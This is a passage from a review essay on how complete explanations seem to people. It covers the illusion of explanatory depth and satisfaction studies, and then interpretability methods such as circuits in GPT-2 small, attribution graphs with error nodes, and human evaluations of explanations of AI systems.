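If nobody specifies a question, an average completeness rating may combine judgments about different questions. Suppose readers rate a purely causal answer to a question about an animal 2 out of 5 if they think the question is about purpose, and 4.5 if they think it is about a process. With the proportions Joo and colleagues found, the average would be 0.86 × 2 + 0.14 × 4.5 = 2.35. That figure alone would not show that some readers found the answer nearly complete.

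This could have affected the Zindo ratings. Participants judged explanations of why a factory device narrows an aperture, and people usually take "why" questions about manufactured objects to be about purpose. A chain of causes doesn't give the device's purpose, which may be one reason even chains scored only slightly above the middle of the scale. But Joo and colleagues asked about features, such as the holes in a baking tool, and people may interpret questions about an object's behaviour differently.

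Researchers could also use the same facts to test the question-relative view directly. On that view, participants who know about both the morning indoors and the companion should find the two-sentence explanation less complete if they are asking about the companion. On Korman and Khemlani's theory, the explanation fits into one mental model whichever question they ask, so the ratings should be the same.

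### Choosing a question to suit the explanation

If completeness depends on the question, people can make a poor explanation look complete by choosing a question it answers. Suppose a ladder breaks under a customer, and the manufacturer explains that the customer was standing on it. This explains why the ladder broke then and not while it was in the shed. But the customer wants to know why it broke when other ladders of the same model hold.

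Defenders of the view can reply that the manufacturer can choose a question but can't decide what answers it. If the customer has asked about the other ladders, and those ladders hold people just as heavy, the customer's weight is the wrong answer. Krickel and colleagues hold that anyone who wants explanations to be objective needs criteria for completeness that don't depend on taste or interest. In Kohar's scheme, the contrast is part of the request for an explanation, so the person asking can fix it before hearing the answer.

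Judging completeness by the question asked protects only people who know what to ask. A customer who hasn't heard about the other ladders may accept the manufacturer's answer. Kohar raises a related difficulty with a car travelling at 90 km/h. We can ask why it isn't travelling at 88, or at 80, or standing still, and so on without end. If each of these contrasts had its own mechanism, the car would have endlessly many mechanisms, but scientists normally use one model to answer many questions.

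Kohar's solution is that there is one mechanism and people can ask many questions about it. This also suggests comparing explanations by how many contrasts each can explain, so that the explainer doesn't get to pick the question. An account that mentions both the customer's weight and a cracked rung can explain why the ladder broke that day and why the other ladders didn't.

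## Whether an explanation that seems complete has been understood

A customer who hears that a ladder broke because of a cracked rung may find the explanation complete without knowing why the crack made the rung give way. The customer has judged the explanation without testing how much of it they understood. People can also feel that they understand a ladder, a zip or a toilet well until someone asks them to explain it. The best-known research on this is about people judging their own explanations, so it applies only indirectly to readers judging someone else's.

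### Rating, explaining and rating again

Rozenblit and Keil (2002) coined the term "illusion of explanatory depth" for people's tendency to think they understand how things work in more detail than they do. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their procedure. Participants first learned to use a scale from 1 to 7, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. They then rated how well they understood how 48 things worked, such as zips and can openers. Next they wrote out how four of these worked, linking the steps in a causal chain. They also answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. Finally, they rated their understanding again.

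Participants claimed to understand more before writing their explanations than afterwards. General overconfidence can't easily account for this, because people overestimated their knowledge of mechanisms more than that of national capitals, film plots or how to cook pasta. *Knowing the limits of one's understanding* (Mills and Keil, 2004) likewise describes adults as much more accurate about facts, stories and procedures than about mechanisms.

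One reason may be that people know a lot about familiar devices, but not about their mechanisms. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests that people confuse knowing how to operate a device with knowing how its parts interact. Someone who asks how a Bluetooth speaker works usually wants to know how to connect a phone to it rather than how short-range radio carries the music.

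### What students noticed in their own explanations

Wilson and Marsh (2023), in *Perceptions of Explanation Completeness Help Decrease Knowledge Overestimation*, tried to find out what people notice while writing explanations, since the fall in ratings doesn't show this by itself. In their study, 51 students at Lehigh University rated their understanding of ten devices, then explained five of them: a zip, a can opener, piano keys, a flush toilet and a car's ignition. They had instructions to state how each step causes the next and to "tell as complete a story as you can, with no gaps". After each explanation, they rated their understanding of that device again.

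The average rating fell from 4.23 to 3.54 on the seven-point scale. Wilson and Marsh write that they averaged the ratings across devices before testing this drop, but the degrees of freedom in their test correspond to 255 observations, five per student, which makes the drop look more certain than it was. This probably matters little, because other researchers had already found the same drop many times.

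Across the five devices, students lowered their ratings 52% of the time after writing an explanation. For the zip, 65% lowered their rating and 16% raised it. For the flush toilet, 39% lowered it and 31% raised it, and the average did not reliably change. Students whose ratings didn't fall may have understood the device as well as they thought, or they may have written a poor explanation without realising it. Nobody scored the explanations for correctness, so the study can't distinguish these possibilities.

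After explaining all five devices, the students judged from memory how complete and accurate each explanation had been. Two coders also counted the causal links in each explanation. A link was one part acting on another, such as the user clamping down on the handles of a can opener. Wilson and Marsh then tested which of these measures predicted the change in understanding.

| Measure | Average | Effect of one extra unit on the change in understanding | p |
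|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the possible information produced (0 to 100%) | 42.9 | 0.022 | < .001 |
| Included all the big, important parts (1 to 7) | 4.52 | 0.177 | .028 |
| Included all the small, less important details (1 to 7) | 2.93 | −0.020 | .751 |
| Number of causal links | 4.36 | 0.063 | .039 |

A positive effect means that students with higher scores lowered their ratings less. Suppose one student thinks they produced 30% of the possible information, and an otherwise identical student thinks they produced 60%. The first student's rating should fall by 30 × 0.022 = 0.66 points more than the second's, about as much as the average fall. None of the three questions about accuracy reliably predicted the change.

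Students generally admitted to leaving out small details. Those who thought they had left out more also tended to think they had given less of the possible information (a correlation of 0.63). But reported omissions of small details did not predict the fall in understanding after controlling for the other measures. Wilson and Marsh conclude that people regard an explanation as complete when it has the major parts. The wording of the question may have contributed to this result. It called the details "less important", so a student who thought a missing detail mattered would probably have reported it as a missing big part. The estimate is also imprecise, as the data are compatible with a difference of about 0.6 points between students at opposite ends of the scale for small details.

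The order of the questions is another problem, because students judged completeness after lowering their ratings. Someone who had just decided that they didn't understand car ignitions might have inferred that their explanation had gaps. Wilson and Marsh think this unlikely but can't rule it out. The number of causal links avoids the problem, since students wrote the links before they re-rated anything. But its effect was small, and the coders counted false links along with true ones, so it doesn't measure completeness either.

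### Whether finding gaps lowers the ratings

Meyers and colleagues (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, found that people who had tried to explain how a zip works then claimed to know less about how snow forms. If people lower their ratings because they find gaps in a particular explanation, only their rating for zips should have fallen, since those gaps reveal nothing about snow.

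In *Strength and Persistence of the Illusion of Explanatory Depth*, Wilson had participants explain six devices and rate their understanding of twelve. Wilson expected ratings to fall less for the unexplained devices than for the explained ones, but they fell more. The quality of people's explanations had no detectable influence on this. In a second experiment, part of the fall in ratings lasted a week, even for devices new to the participants.

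One explanation is that people who fail to explain a zip reasonably conclude that they would fail with other things too. Another is that they learn from writing what the experimenter means by "understand". If someone first rates how well they can use a zip and then how well they can say what makes its teeth lock together, part of the fall would come from answering a different question, not from discovering their ignorance. The examples at the start should have prevented this, since they included a full explanation of how a crossbow works, but people may not have kept that standard in mind while rating a long list of devices.

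Wilson and Marsh also consider regression to the mean, in which unusually high or low ratings move towards the average when repeated. This can't easily explain the fall, because the researchers chose the devices in advance rather than for their high ratings. Low ratings should therefore have risen as high ones fell.

Writing seems to have some effect of its own. Wilson cites work by Johnson and colleagues (2016) in which thinking carefully about an explanation lowered ratings, but less than writing it out did. In the experiments by Meyers and colleagues, people who only copied out an explanation also lowered their ratings, but less than those who wrote their own. Discovering gaps is therefore probably only one cause of the fall.

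### Gaps that appear as understanding grows

The rating experiments collect ratings before and after people write. Miyake's sewing-machine study instead followed people as they worked something out. *Constructive interaction*, by O'Malley, Draper and Riley, describes the method Miyake developed as recording two people while they discuss a topic they don't fully understand.

People explaining the machine had good reason to keep changing their minds about whether they understood it, because an answer can raise a question they could not have asked before. Suppose they work out that the needle's thread loops around a second thread under the cloth. They now know what holds the stitch together, but they may wonder how one thread can loop around another when neither has a free end. (The loop passes around the whole bobbin that holds the lower thread.)

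An explanation can therefore seem less complete to someone because they understand it better, which makes the students' ratings harder to interpret. A student who gave a low rating after explaining piano keys might have written almost nothing, or might have got far enough to discover a difficult question. Students who included fewer causal links tended to lower their ratings more, which suggests that writing almost nothing was the more common reason, but the association was weak.

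### Whether satisfied readers have learned anything

Someone reading a finished explanation doesn't have to produce anything. Liquin and Lombrozo (2022), in *Motivated to learn*, asked whether readers' satisfaction with an explanation reflects what they have learned from it. They did not ask about completeness, but readers can report either one without testing themselves.

In the first of five studies by Liquin and Lombrozo, 184 adults read answers from a book of facts to questions such as why some stars explode. They found an answer more satisfying when they thought it had taught them more. In the second study, 396 adults each read one textbook explanation and then answered four multiple-choice questions about it. Satisfaction had no detectable relationship with their scores, even on questions about the details that mattered to the explanation. But the test was crude, with only four questions,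 and the researchers did not check what participants knew beforehand.

The third study used a better test, in which 320 adults tried to reproduce explanations from memory as if they were explaining them to someone else. People had been more satisfied with the explanations they reproduced more faithfully, but the relationship was weak. They had rated explanations they couldn't remember at all only 0.56 points lower on a seven-point scale than the ones they could.

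The fourth study, of 525 adults, included bad explanations, some of them circular. It also added irrelevant detail from a more basic science to some explanations, such as neuroscience in an explanation of a psychological finding. Satisfaction was related to recall only for the good explanations, and even more weakly than before. The irrelevant detail made explanations slightly more satisfying, by 0.10 standard deviations, but didn't improve recall. Good explanations were more satisfying than bad ones by a much larger margin, 0.46 standard deviations. Satisfaction therefore helped somewhat to distinguish good explanations from bad ones, but it was a poor indicator of how much readers had taken in.

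Liquin and Lombrozo suggest that people liked the irrelevant detail because they thought it had taught them something relevant. In their last study, however, they gave 204 people a sham assessment that supposedly predicted how they would respond to each explanation. One group found explanations labelled "high learning" more satisfying, although the labels were random. The other group thought they had learned more from explanations that supposedly suited their tastes. If satisfaction and a sense of learning increase each other, the fourth study can't show that the sense of learning came first. Liquin and Lombrozo say that a similar analysis of the last study is invalid for this reason.

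In a study by Sulik and colleagues (2023), lay people wrote and rated thousands of answers to "why" questions on many topics. Writers were better at judging how accurate their own answers were than how satisfying other people would find them, though they didn't necessarily judge accuracy well. Answers were more satisfying if they described either a mechanism or a function, so an answer could satisfy readers by saying what something is for without saying how it works.

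### A poor guide, or a sensible place to stop

A feeling of completeness may be weak evidence of understanding until a person has tried to produce the explanation. *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* (2009) argues that people's sense of understanding often doesn't match their actual understanding, and that this may affect scientists too. Shiffrin, Stigler and Keil (2026), in *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences*, give the example of Isaac Newton, who in the 1690s correctly calculated which of three dice outcomes was most probable. But the reason he gave in words was mistaken, and would have led to wrong answers to slightly different problems.

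Newton's mistake also shows the limits of writing out an explanation as a test of understanding, because he put his reasoning into words and still made the error. Writing may reveal a step that the writer can't supply, but it is much less likely to reveal a false step that the writer believes. Applying the explanation to a new case is a better test for false steps, as the variants of the dice problem would have been for Newton.

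A more favourable interpretation is that the feeling signals when to stop asking why, which could otherwise go on for ever. Keil (2003), in *Folkscience*, accepts that people understand the world in far less detail than they think, but points out that they can build fuller theories when needed from skeletal frameworks of expectations, and can judge which other people to rely on. In *The Feasibility of Folk Science* (2012), Keil suggests that scientists may not be so different from everyone else, and that science works anyway. Shiffrin and colleagues regard it as natural not to look deeper when an incomplete theory is useful. The claim that burning fossil fuels causes climate change is a very shallow account, but it can still lead people to develop other sources of energy.

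Overestimating how well one understands a toilet matters little if one only has to flush it, but more if one has to repair it. A sensible rule for when to stop seeking further explanation would therefore be stricter when more depended on the explanation. The experiments on devices did not vary what depended on the explanation, so they don't show whether people's feelings of completeness follow such a rule.

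Liquin and Lombrozo's second study gives some reason to doubt that satisfaction with an answer makes people stop inquiring. If it did, people who were more satisfied with an answer should have lost more of their curiosity about the question. Curiosity did fall after people read an answer, but it fell no further among those who found the answer more satisfying, and they were also more curious about related questions. Perhaps receiving any answer is enough for people to move on from a question, and satisfaction encourages them to ask others.

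The favourable and sceptical interpretations are largely compatible. The feeling that an explanation is complete can be a reasonable signal that further effort isn't worthwhile, but it is a mistake to use it to measure what a person knows.

Researchers disagree about whether to call the feeling of understanding an illusion. Shiffrin and colleagues list nine overlapping illusions of understanding, including the beliefs that the best experts fully understand something and that an explanation one has received is correct and complete. They consider such illusions inevitable in a universe that is infinitely or almost infinitely complex. Heck (2026), in *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding*, replies that if every explanation is incomplete, incompleteness alone should not count as an illusion. Heck would keep the word for cases such as scientists ignoring evidence against their explanations or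 not realising how limited the scope of those explanations is.

This is a useful restriction, though Shiffrin and colleagues already define the illusion mainly as a false belief about how much one understands. A student who rates their understanding of a zip at 3 both before and after explaining it understands it incompletely but has no apparent illusion. If the rating falls from 5 to 3, the student probably had one, unless they had changed how they interpreted the scale. Heck recommends that scientists expose their own illusions by stating explanations as formal models and registering predictions before seeing the data, because both methods make it harder to overlook a missing assumption.

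### From writers to readers

Findings about people who write explanations support only limited conclusions about people who read them. A student explaining how a car starts has nothing to write if they don't know what connects the key to the engine, but someone reading a finished explanation may fill in a missing step without noticing. Readers might therefore be even slower than writers to find gaps, but the experiments on writers don't test this.

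Some evidence suggests that readers overestimate their understanding. Wilson describes experiments by Sloman and Rabb (2016) in which people read about invented phenomena and rated their own understanding higher if they were told that scientists understood the phenomena and had made their knowledge easy to obtain. *Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding* argues that viewers are prone to the same mistake because they assume that understanding what they can observe means understanding the mechanism beneath it.

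Readers might also be more critical than writers. Wilson and Marsh suggest that people may be biased towards believing what they have written themselves, and this bias does not apply to readers of someone else's text. Sulik and colleagues found that writers are relatively poor at judging how satisfying others will find their answers, which is another reason not to substitute writers' judgments for readers'.

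Liquin and Lombrozo's studies are better evidence about readers, because their participants judged explanations that other people had written. An overseer reading an account of an AI model's behaviour is in a similar position, though the participants had no decision to make. The recall study came close to connecting the two kinds of research, because its participants rated an explanation and later tried to reproduce it, but they did not rate it again afterwards. A second rating of both the explanation and their own understanding would have shown whether people who fail to reproduce an explanation think less of the explanation or only of their own understanding.

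## Explanations of a model's inner workings: measured gaps and readers' ratings

Researchers can switch off any part of an AI model and see what changes, so they could compare how complete an interpretability explanation is with how complete readers think it is. But they have done much more work on measuring completeness than on asking readers about it.

### Circuits and backup causes

A circuit is a subset of a model's parts that supposedly produces a particular behaviour. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) described one in GPT-2 small, a language model that is tiny by current standards. The circuit helps the model complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". It consists of 26 attention heads, which carry information from one position in the text to another. In outline, some heads detect that "John" appears twice.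 This causes other heads to steer attention away from "John", which causes the "name mover" heads to copy the remaining name to the output.

Wang and colleagues scored performance by how much more strongly the model favoured the right name than the wrong one. The whole model averaged 3.56. To test the circuit alone, they replaced the output of every head outside it with that head's average output over similar sentences about three unrelated people. The circuit scored 87% of the whole model's average.

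The explanation looks almost complete, but when Wang and colleagues knocked out all the name mover heads, the score fell by only 5% because other heads took over the copying. The team identified eight of these backup heads and included them in the circuit.

They also proposed a test for such cases, which knocks out the same set of circuit parts, K, from both the circuit C and the full model M. If the circuit is complete, the scores F(C without K) and F(M without K) should stay close for every K.

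A toy case shows why this is stricter than comparing outputs. Suppose parts X and Y can each produce the right answer alone, and a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0.

| Parts knocked out | Full model | Circuit that names only X | Circuit that names X and Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| X | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Y | 1 | – | 1 |
| X and Y | 0 | – | 0 |

The circuit that includes only X matches the model perfectly until someone removes X, so the explanation "X causes the answer" has no visible gap even though it omits a backup cause. If the model had needed both parts, X alone would have scored 0, and the omission would have been obvious from the start. Comparing outputs can therefore reveal a missing cause that the outcome needed, but it can overlook one that would have been enough by itself.

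A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, so Wang and colleagues could try only some of them. When they knocked out random sets of heads, or whole groups with the same function, the circuit's score stayed close to the model's. They then searched for the worst case by adding heads to K one at a time to widen the difference. For some of the resulting sets, the two scores differed by up to 3.09, or 87% of the model's full score. Most of these sets mixed heads from different groups and had no obvious interpretation. The circuit is therefore incomplete, but the test doesn't show what is missing.

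Wang and colleagues also tested a simpler circuit without the backup heads or the heads that push against the right answer. Its score differed from the model's by only 0.1, compared with 0.46 for the fuller circuit, so someone who compared only the outputs would have preferred the less complete explanation. The simpler circuit did much worse when Wang and colleagues knocked out random sets or whole groups of heads.

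The knock-out test can also miss parts of the cause. GPT-2 small contains layers called MLPs, which process the information at each position separately. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all the MLPs after the first layer, the model could no longer do the task, so the MLPs are part of the cause. But the test can't detect that the circuit omits them, because the researchers left them running in both the circuit and the full model when comparing the two.

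Despite its gaps, the explanation supported a correct prediction. If the model works by spotting the repeated name, repeating both names should confuse it. Adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" made the model favour the wrong name 23% of the time, compared with 0.4% when the extra sentence repeated John's name. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that someone could have thought of this trick without knowing the circuit.

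### Gaps that an attribution graph marks

Wang and colleagues explained how a model performs one task across many sentences. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, introduced a method for explaining a single output. The researchers trained a substitute for the model's MLPs, built from "features" that often correspond to recognisable concepts, such as Michael Jordan or naming a sport. An attribution graph shows how the prompt's words and the active features contributed to the model's next word.

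In the smaller of the two models Ameisen and colleagues studied, the best version of the substitute chose the same next word as the original on only about half of a set of moderately difficult prompts. When they study a particular prompt, they therefore add a correction wherever the substitute differs from the original, so that the output matches exactly. The graph shows these corrections as error nodes. Ameisen and colleagues say these nodes "pop out of nowhere", because they feed into other nodes but nothing feeds into them.

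An error node is a marked gap because it shows the reader that something unexplained influenced the answer. In one example, the model refused a request for malware that was written in scrambled capitals. Nearly all the graph's nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so Ameisen and colleagues couldn't trace what had led to the refusal. A reader would probably not think that graph was complete.

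Ameisen and colleagues use two scores to measure how much of a graph's influence comes from error nodes. The completeness score is the share of the input to the important nodes that comes from words and features. The replacement score is the share of the influence on the output that traces back to the words of the prompt.

Suppose a word activates feature A, A activates feature B, and B promotes the output, and that at each of these three steps 80% of the input comes from the previous item and 20% from an error node. The completeness score is 0.8, but the replacement score is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, about 0.51. One could fairly describe this graph as 80% complete or as explaining about half the output.

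The two scores also differ in practice. One example graph scored 0.80 for completeness and 0.61 for replacement. When Ameisen and colleagues used a simpler kind of substitute on the same prompt, completeness hardly changed, at 0.78, but replacement fell to 0.37. The simpler kind tends to produce longer paths, and each extra step can add error.

Both scores describe influence within the graph and are calculated without knocking out any part of the original model, so they don't measure completeness as Wang and colleagues define it.

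A full graph can have millions of connections even for a short prompt, so Ameisen and colleagues prune the least influential parts and count the removed parts as unexplained. They report the following results for one prompt about an acronym.

| Pruning threshold | Nodes left | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.90 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.80 (the default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.70 | 27 | 0.58 |

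Pruning the graph from 236 nodes to 27 makes it far easier to read but reduces its measured completeness by a third. Readers might well find the smaller graph more complete, since they could follow it from beginning to end, but Ameisen and colleagues didn't ask readers to rate either graph.

### Steps that a published figure skips

Even 55 nodes are too many for most readers, so Ameisen and colleagues draw simpler diagrams by hand, combining features that play the same role into one box. In the acronym prompt, for example, three features respond to the word "digital" in different contexts, but only the word's first letter matters for the acronym. They tried to automate the grouping, but no method covered all the cases they needed. They leave readers to decide whether the groups make sense.

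The boxes in these diagrams represent groups of features, so the error nodes that mark gaps in the graph disappear, and a gap can become a skipped step. Ameisen and colleagues also leave out features that they consider necessary but "boring", such as those that detect that a prompt is a maths problem. They deliberately did not measure how much of the model's behaviour the diagrams account for. They say plainly that the circuits they describe are partial, but a reader who sees only the diagram gets no such warning.

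The full graph also leaves out some steps. The method takes as given which earlier words the model attends to, without explaining why. In one example, the model was asked whether the Second World War ended in (A) 1776, (B) 1945 or (C) 1865. The graph connects the answer "B" to a feature that is active on the text after "(B)", but it doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct. Ameisen and colleagues say the graph "skips over" the interesting part.

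No error node marks this omission, and the usual checks wouldn't find it either. The researchers test a graph by suppressing some features and seeing whether the others respond as the graph predicts. Because they hold the attention pattern fixed, the test can't reveal what the graph leaves out about attention. The knock-out test on GPT-2 small had the same problem with the MLPs.

These checks still reveal a good deal about the parts the graph includes. When the model added 36 and 59, the graph showed one path for the last digit and others for the approximate size of the sum. Suppressing the features for the 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98, as if the model had kept the tens digit but added 9 and 9. Suppressing the features for the 9 gave 91, although the same reasoning predicts 92. In broader tests, predictions of such changes' effects were fairly accurate one layer later but much less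 accurate many layers later.

Merging repeated steps can also hide part of the process. Given "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", one version of the method finds a path of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The main version reduces them to features in the first layer. This makes the graph easier to read, but it no longer shows that features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforce each other along the way. Whether this counts as a causal gap depends on the question. A reader hardly needs the seven steps to understand why the model says "Denmark", but would need them to predict what happens after suppressing one of them.

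The default graph also shows only active features, although an inactive feature can matter just as much. A companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to nine behaviours of Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers found that features for familiar names suppress the model's "can't answer" features, which they identified by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin". Explaining why the model made up an answer therefore requires explaining why its "can't answer" features were inactive. People often ignore absent causes even when an explanation mentions them, so they seem unlikely to notice on their own that the graph leaves out inactive features.

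An attribution graph explains one output, and a reader may wonder whether it applies to others. The companion paper gives some reason to think it might. Willison notes in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* that the model used similar circuits for the same prompt in three languages.

### Several circuits for one behaviour

Two different circuits can pass the same test. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two layers of three units, small enough that they could check every possible circuit in it. The network had to output 1 if exactly one of its two inputs was 1. They found 85 circuits that reproduced its answers perfectly. Each circuit allowed an average of about 536 interpretations of what its units were computing. That makes more than 45,000 explanations of the network, most of them incompatible with one another.

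As Méloux and colleagues widened the networks' layers from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000. None of the networks had only one explanation. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, but the reduction levelled off after four tasks.

These circuits, however, only had to match the network's outputs. In the toy case, X alone, Y alone, and X with Y all do that, but only the circuit that includes both parts passes the knock-out test. A stricter test might therefore rule out many of the 85, and Méloux and colleagues suggest considering criteria that require researchers to justify leaving a part out. But knocking out parts would not show what the remaining parts compute, since all 536 interpretations of a circuit refer to the same parts.

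Nobody has shown that the problem is as severe in large language models. Méloux and colleagues trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers. They couldn't check whether the earlier layers contain a valid circuit, but if they do, the whole network has at least 3,209. They accept that large models might not have the problem, but say someone would need to show why.

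Having several valid circuits is a different problem from having a causal gap, because each circuit could be complete by the chosen standard. This may not matter to someone who only wants to predict or control the model, but it matters more to an overseer who wants to know what the model did. Méloux and colleagues cite psychological work suggesting that people expect a phenomenon to have one coherent explanation, and a clear diagram of one circuit does not correct that expectation.

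A circuit can also depend on the examples that researchers used to find it. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) returned to the task with Mary and John. One circuit, found on sentences about two people, scored 0.07 for faithfulness on those sentences and −0.62 on sentences about three people. But 0.07 was already poor, and some other circuits did about as well on a new kind of sentence as on the kind used to find them. These circuits, which kept only 5% of the model's connections, are weak evidence that a good circuit would fail to generalise.

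The size of the circuit needed also depends on how much of the model's output it has to reproduce. Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs*, found that a small part of a model, mostly in its early layers, could reproduce the model's probabilities for the most likely next words. A small circuit might therefore explain why the model chose "Mary" while leaving out much of what determines the probabilities of less likely words.

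### Methods and standards in 2026

Other researchers have since adapted attribution graphs to new models and automated parts of the work. A public program, *circuit-tracer*, lets anyone build graphs with error nodes for models that have suitable features. *DifFRACT* (2026) extended the method to a model that generates images. It shrinks its graphs by merging error nodes from different positions in the image or text, so a reader can see that something is missing but not exactly where. Even so, half of its pruned graphs for image features had more than 310 nodes.

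*ADAG* (2026) automatically groups a graph's parts and describes each group, so no one has to draw boxes by hand. It uses the model's own neurons instead of a trained substitute, which avoids one source of error. Its graphs therefore have no error nodes, but the tracing can still miss things, and readers have no error nodes to alert them when it does.

Labels can mislead readers as well. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the Jacobian lens, a recent tool that translates a model's internal activity into the words that activity would make the model more likely to produce. The tool shows only fragments of long words. If it shows "photo", the model may be representing photographs or photoperiodism, the response of plants and animals to day length. A reader could easily complete the fragment with the wrong word without noticing the ambiguity.

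Barez and colleagues recommend judging interpretability explanations by five criteria: whether the parts that seem important really are, how much of the behaviour the explanation covers, whether the result is stable, whether the parts cause the behaviour, and whether the explanation helps people. They advise researchers to report the results for all five, not just the favourable ones.

Two of their causal measures complement each other in the toy case. Sufficiency is the share of performance that remains when only the named parts are active. Necessity is the share lost when those parts are knocked out. For X alone, sufficiency is 1 and necessity is 0, because Y takes over when X is knocked out. For X and Y together, both measures are 1. Reporting only sufficiency would make X look like the whole explanation, and reporting only necessity would make it look irrelevant.

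Barez and colleagues suggest testing whether people predict a model's behaviour better with an explanation than without it. If readers predict 70% of new cases correctly with a circuit diagram and 55% without, the diagram improves their accuracy by 15 percentage points. Their other tests with people check whether they can fix errors and whether they interpret an explanation consistently. None of these tests measures how complete the explanation seems, so a researcher could follow all the recommendations without finding out whether readers overestimate its completeness.

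Human studies are expensive, and some researchers have looked for alternatives. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) tests automated systems partly by whether they reproduce six published circuit analyses. One of these is by Wang and colleagues, whose circuit failed their own hardest test, so a system that reproduced their analysis perfectly would also reproduce its gaps. *The Story is Not the Science* (2026) instead evaluates interpretability research by running it, which should make it easier to detect results that don't hold up, even when they are well written up.

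Attribution graphs can also be useful without a human reader. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via its Computational Graph* trained a classifier to detect errors in a model's written reasoning from the structure of its attribution graphs. The structures that indicated errors differed across kinds of reasoning tasks. A graph with large gaps could still contain enough information to detect errors.

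### How people rate explanations of AI systems

*Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2013) came closest to varying measured completeness. The researchers built a program that recommended songs, so they knew exactly how it worked. It first found listeners with similar tastes, then used those listeners' favourite songs to learn what to recommend. The researchers gave 17 people printed explanations that varied in soundness (how accurate each part was) and completeness (how much of the program the explanation described).

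In Kulesza and colleagues' study of a program that recommends songs, the least complete explanations showed 5 similar listeners instead of 15. They also left out the program's confidence and a flow chart showing how the list of artists led to the recommended songs. The researchers made explanations less sound by describing a simpler decision procedure than the one the program used. They scored participants' understanding by subtracting the number of incorrect statements they made about the program from the number of correct ones.

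In a study by Kulesza and colleagues, the group with the most complete and accurate explanations had three of the four highest scores, and only people in that group correctly described how the program chose songs. Most people who received a moderately complete and accurate version scored near the bottom, although the researchers had expected it to work best because it gave people less to read.

The study is especially relevant because people who didn't get the flow chart read about both stages of the program but not how one led to the other, which is much like a marked gap. They also lacked other information, and each group had only four or five people, so we can't tell how much the missing connection mattered.

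Some participants in Kulesza and colleagues' study seem to have noticed that their explanations lacked something. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a review, reports that people liked the accurate but incomplete explanations least and asked for more clarification. They trusted the complete but inaccurate ones less. But the researchers studied understanding, trust and whether the explanations seemed worth the effort, not how complete people thought they were.

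A standard satisfaction scale, which Hoffman and colleagues proposed in *Metrics for Explainable AI* (2018), includes an item on whether the explanation seems complete. Reporting only the average score can hide a low rating on that item. On an eight-item scale, a fall from 5 to 1 on completeness lowers the average by just half a point.

The same work also suggests scoring a person's understanding by the percentage of ideas in an expert's explanation that appear in the person's own. This measures completeness only relative to the expert, so if the expert has missed a backup cause, a person can score 100% without knowing about it.

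Researchers could learn little about gaps from these tools without varying the gaps. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), another review, found that most studies had not varied the quality of explanations, and that none had included a comparison group given obviously deficient ones. Chromik and colleagues (2021) found that people without technical training lowered their ratings of how well they understood an AI system once the researchers tested that understanding, much as people do when tested on how zips work.

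More recent studies have mostly compared different kinds of explanation, or an explanation with none. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) found that people felt they understood an AI system better, and trusted it more, when charts of its decisions came with explanations written by a language model. The study did not vary how much the explanations left out, so an incomplete text might have had the same effect. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) compared types of explanation but did not vary their quality, which it lists as a limitation.

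*How Much Detail Should a Training Data Explanation Include?* comes closer, though it concerns training data rather than a model's inner workings. It reports that people felt most comfortable with summaries, but warns that an explanation can be easy to use without being adequate. People who received all the detail at once didn't consistently produce better critiques than people who received a summary. Those who could open the detail gradually took in much more of it, and reported about as much mental effort as people who read summaries. Length alone may therefore make people miss what an explanation contains, as well as what it lacks.

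Studies of explanations of models' inner parts have usually measured qualities other than completeness. In *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (2025), 100 people rated how many of the concepts in a neuron's description were aligned, precise and relevant. A description saying that a neuron responds to dogs could get full marks on all three even if the neuron also responds to cars. In *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* (2026), six people checked the interpretations of a circuit's parts, but not whether any parts were missing. *ConceptViz* (2025) tested an interpretability tool's usefulness and usability with 12 students.

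Among these recent studies, *CausalXRL* (2026) contains the nearest thing to a causal gap, though it arose by accident. The paper used two kinds of causal graph to explain how AI agents behave. Local graphs explained particular situations, while global graphs summarised overall behaviour but did not show what effect each cause had. The average ratings, apparently out of 5, were as follows.

| Rating | Local graphs | Global graph | Difference |
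|---|---|---|---|
| Helped me understand | 4.63 | 4.50 | 0.13 |
| Satisfying | 4.50 | 4.00 | 0.50 |
| Sufficient | 4.38 | 3.75 | 0.63 |

The global graph scored worst on sufficiency, the rating closest to completeness, and one participant commented on the missing effects. Its rating for understanding was almost as high as the local graphs', so people may have felt that it left something out but that they still understood nearly as much. But the two kinds of graph also differed in what they explained. The averages are consistent with a group of only eight people, which is too few to conclude much from a difference of half a point.

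*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) compared 37 people who received explanations of an agent's mistakes with 33 who didn't. The study plan included separate measures of whether they recognised the causes, how satisfied they were and how much they trusted the agent. The same design could test whether readers notice causal gaps if researchers removed some steps from the explanations and added a question about completeness.

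### What readers of a circuit diagram might overlook

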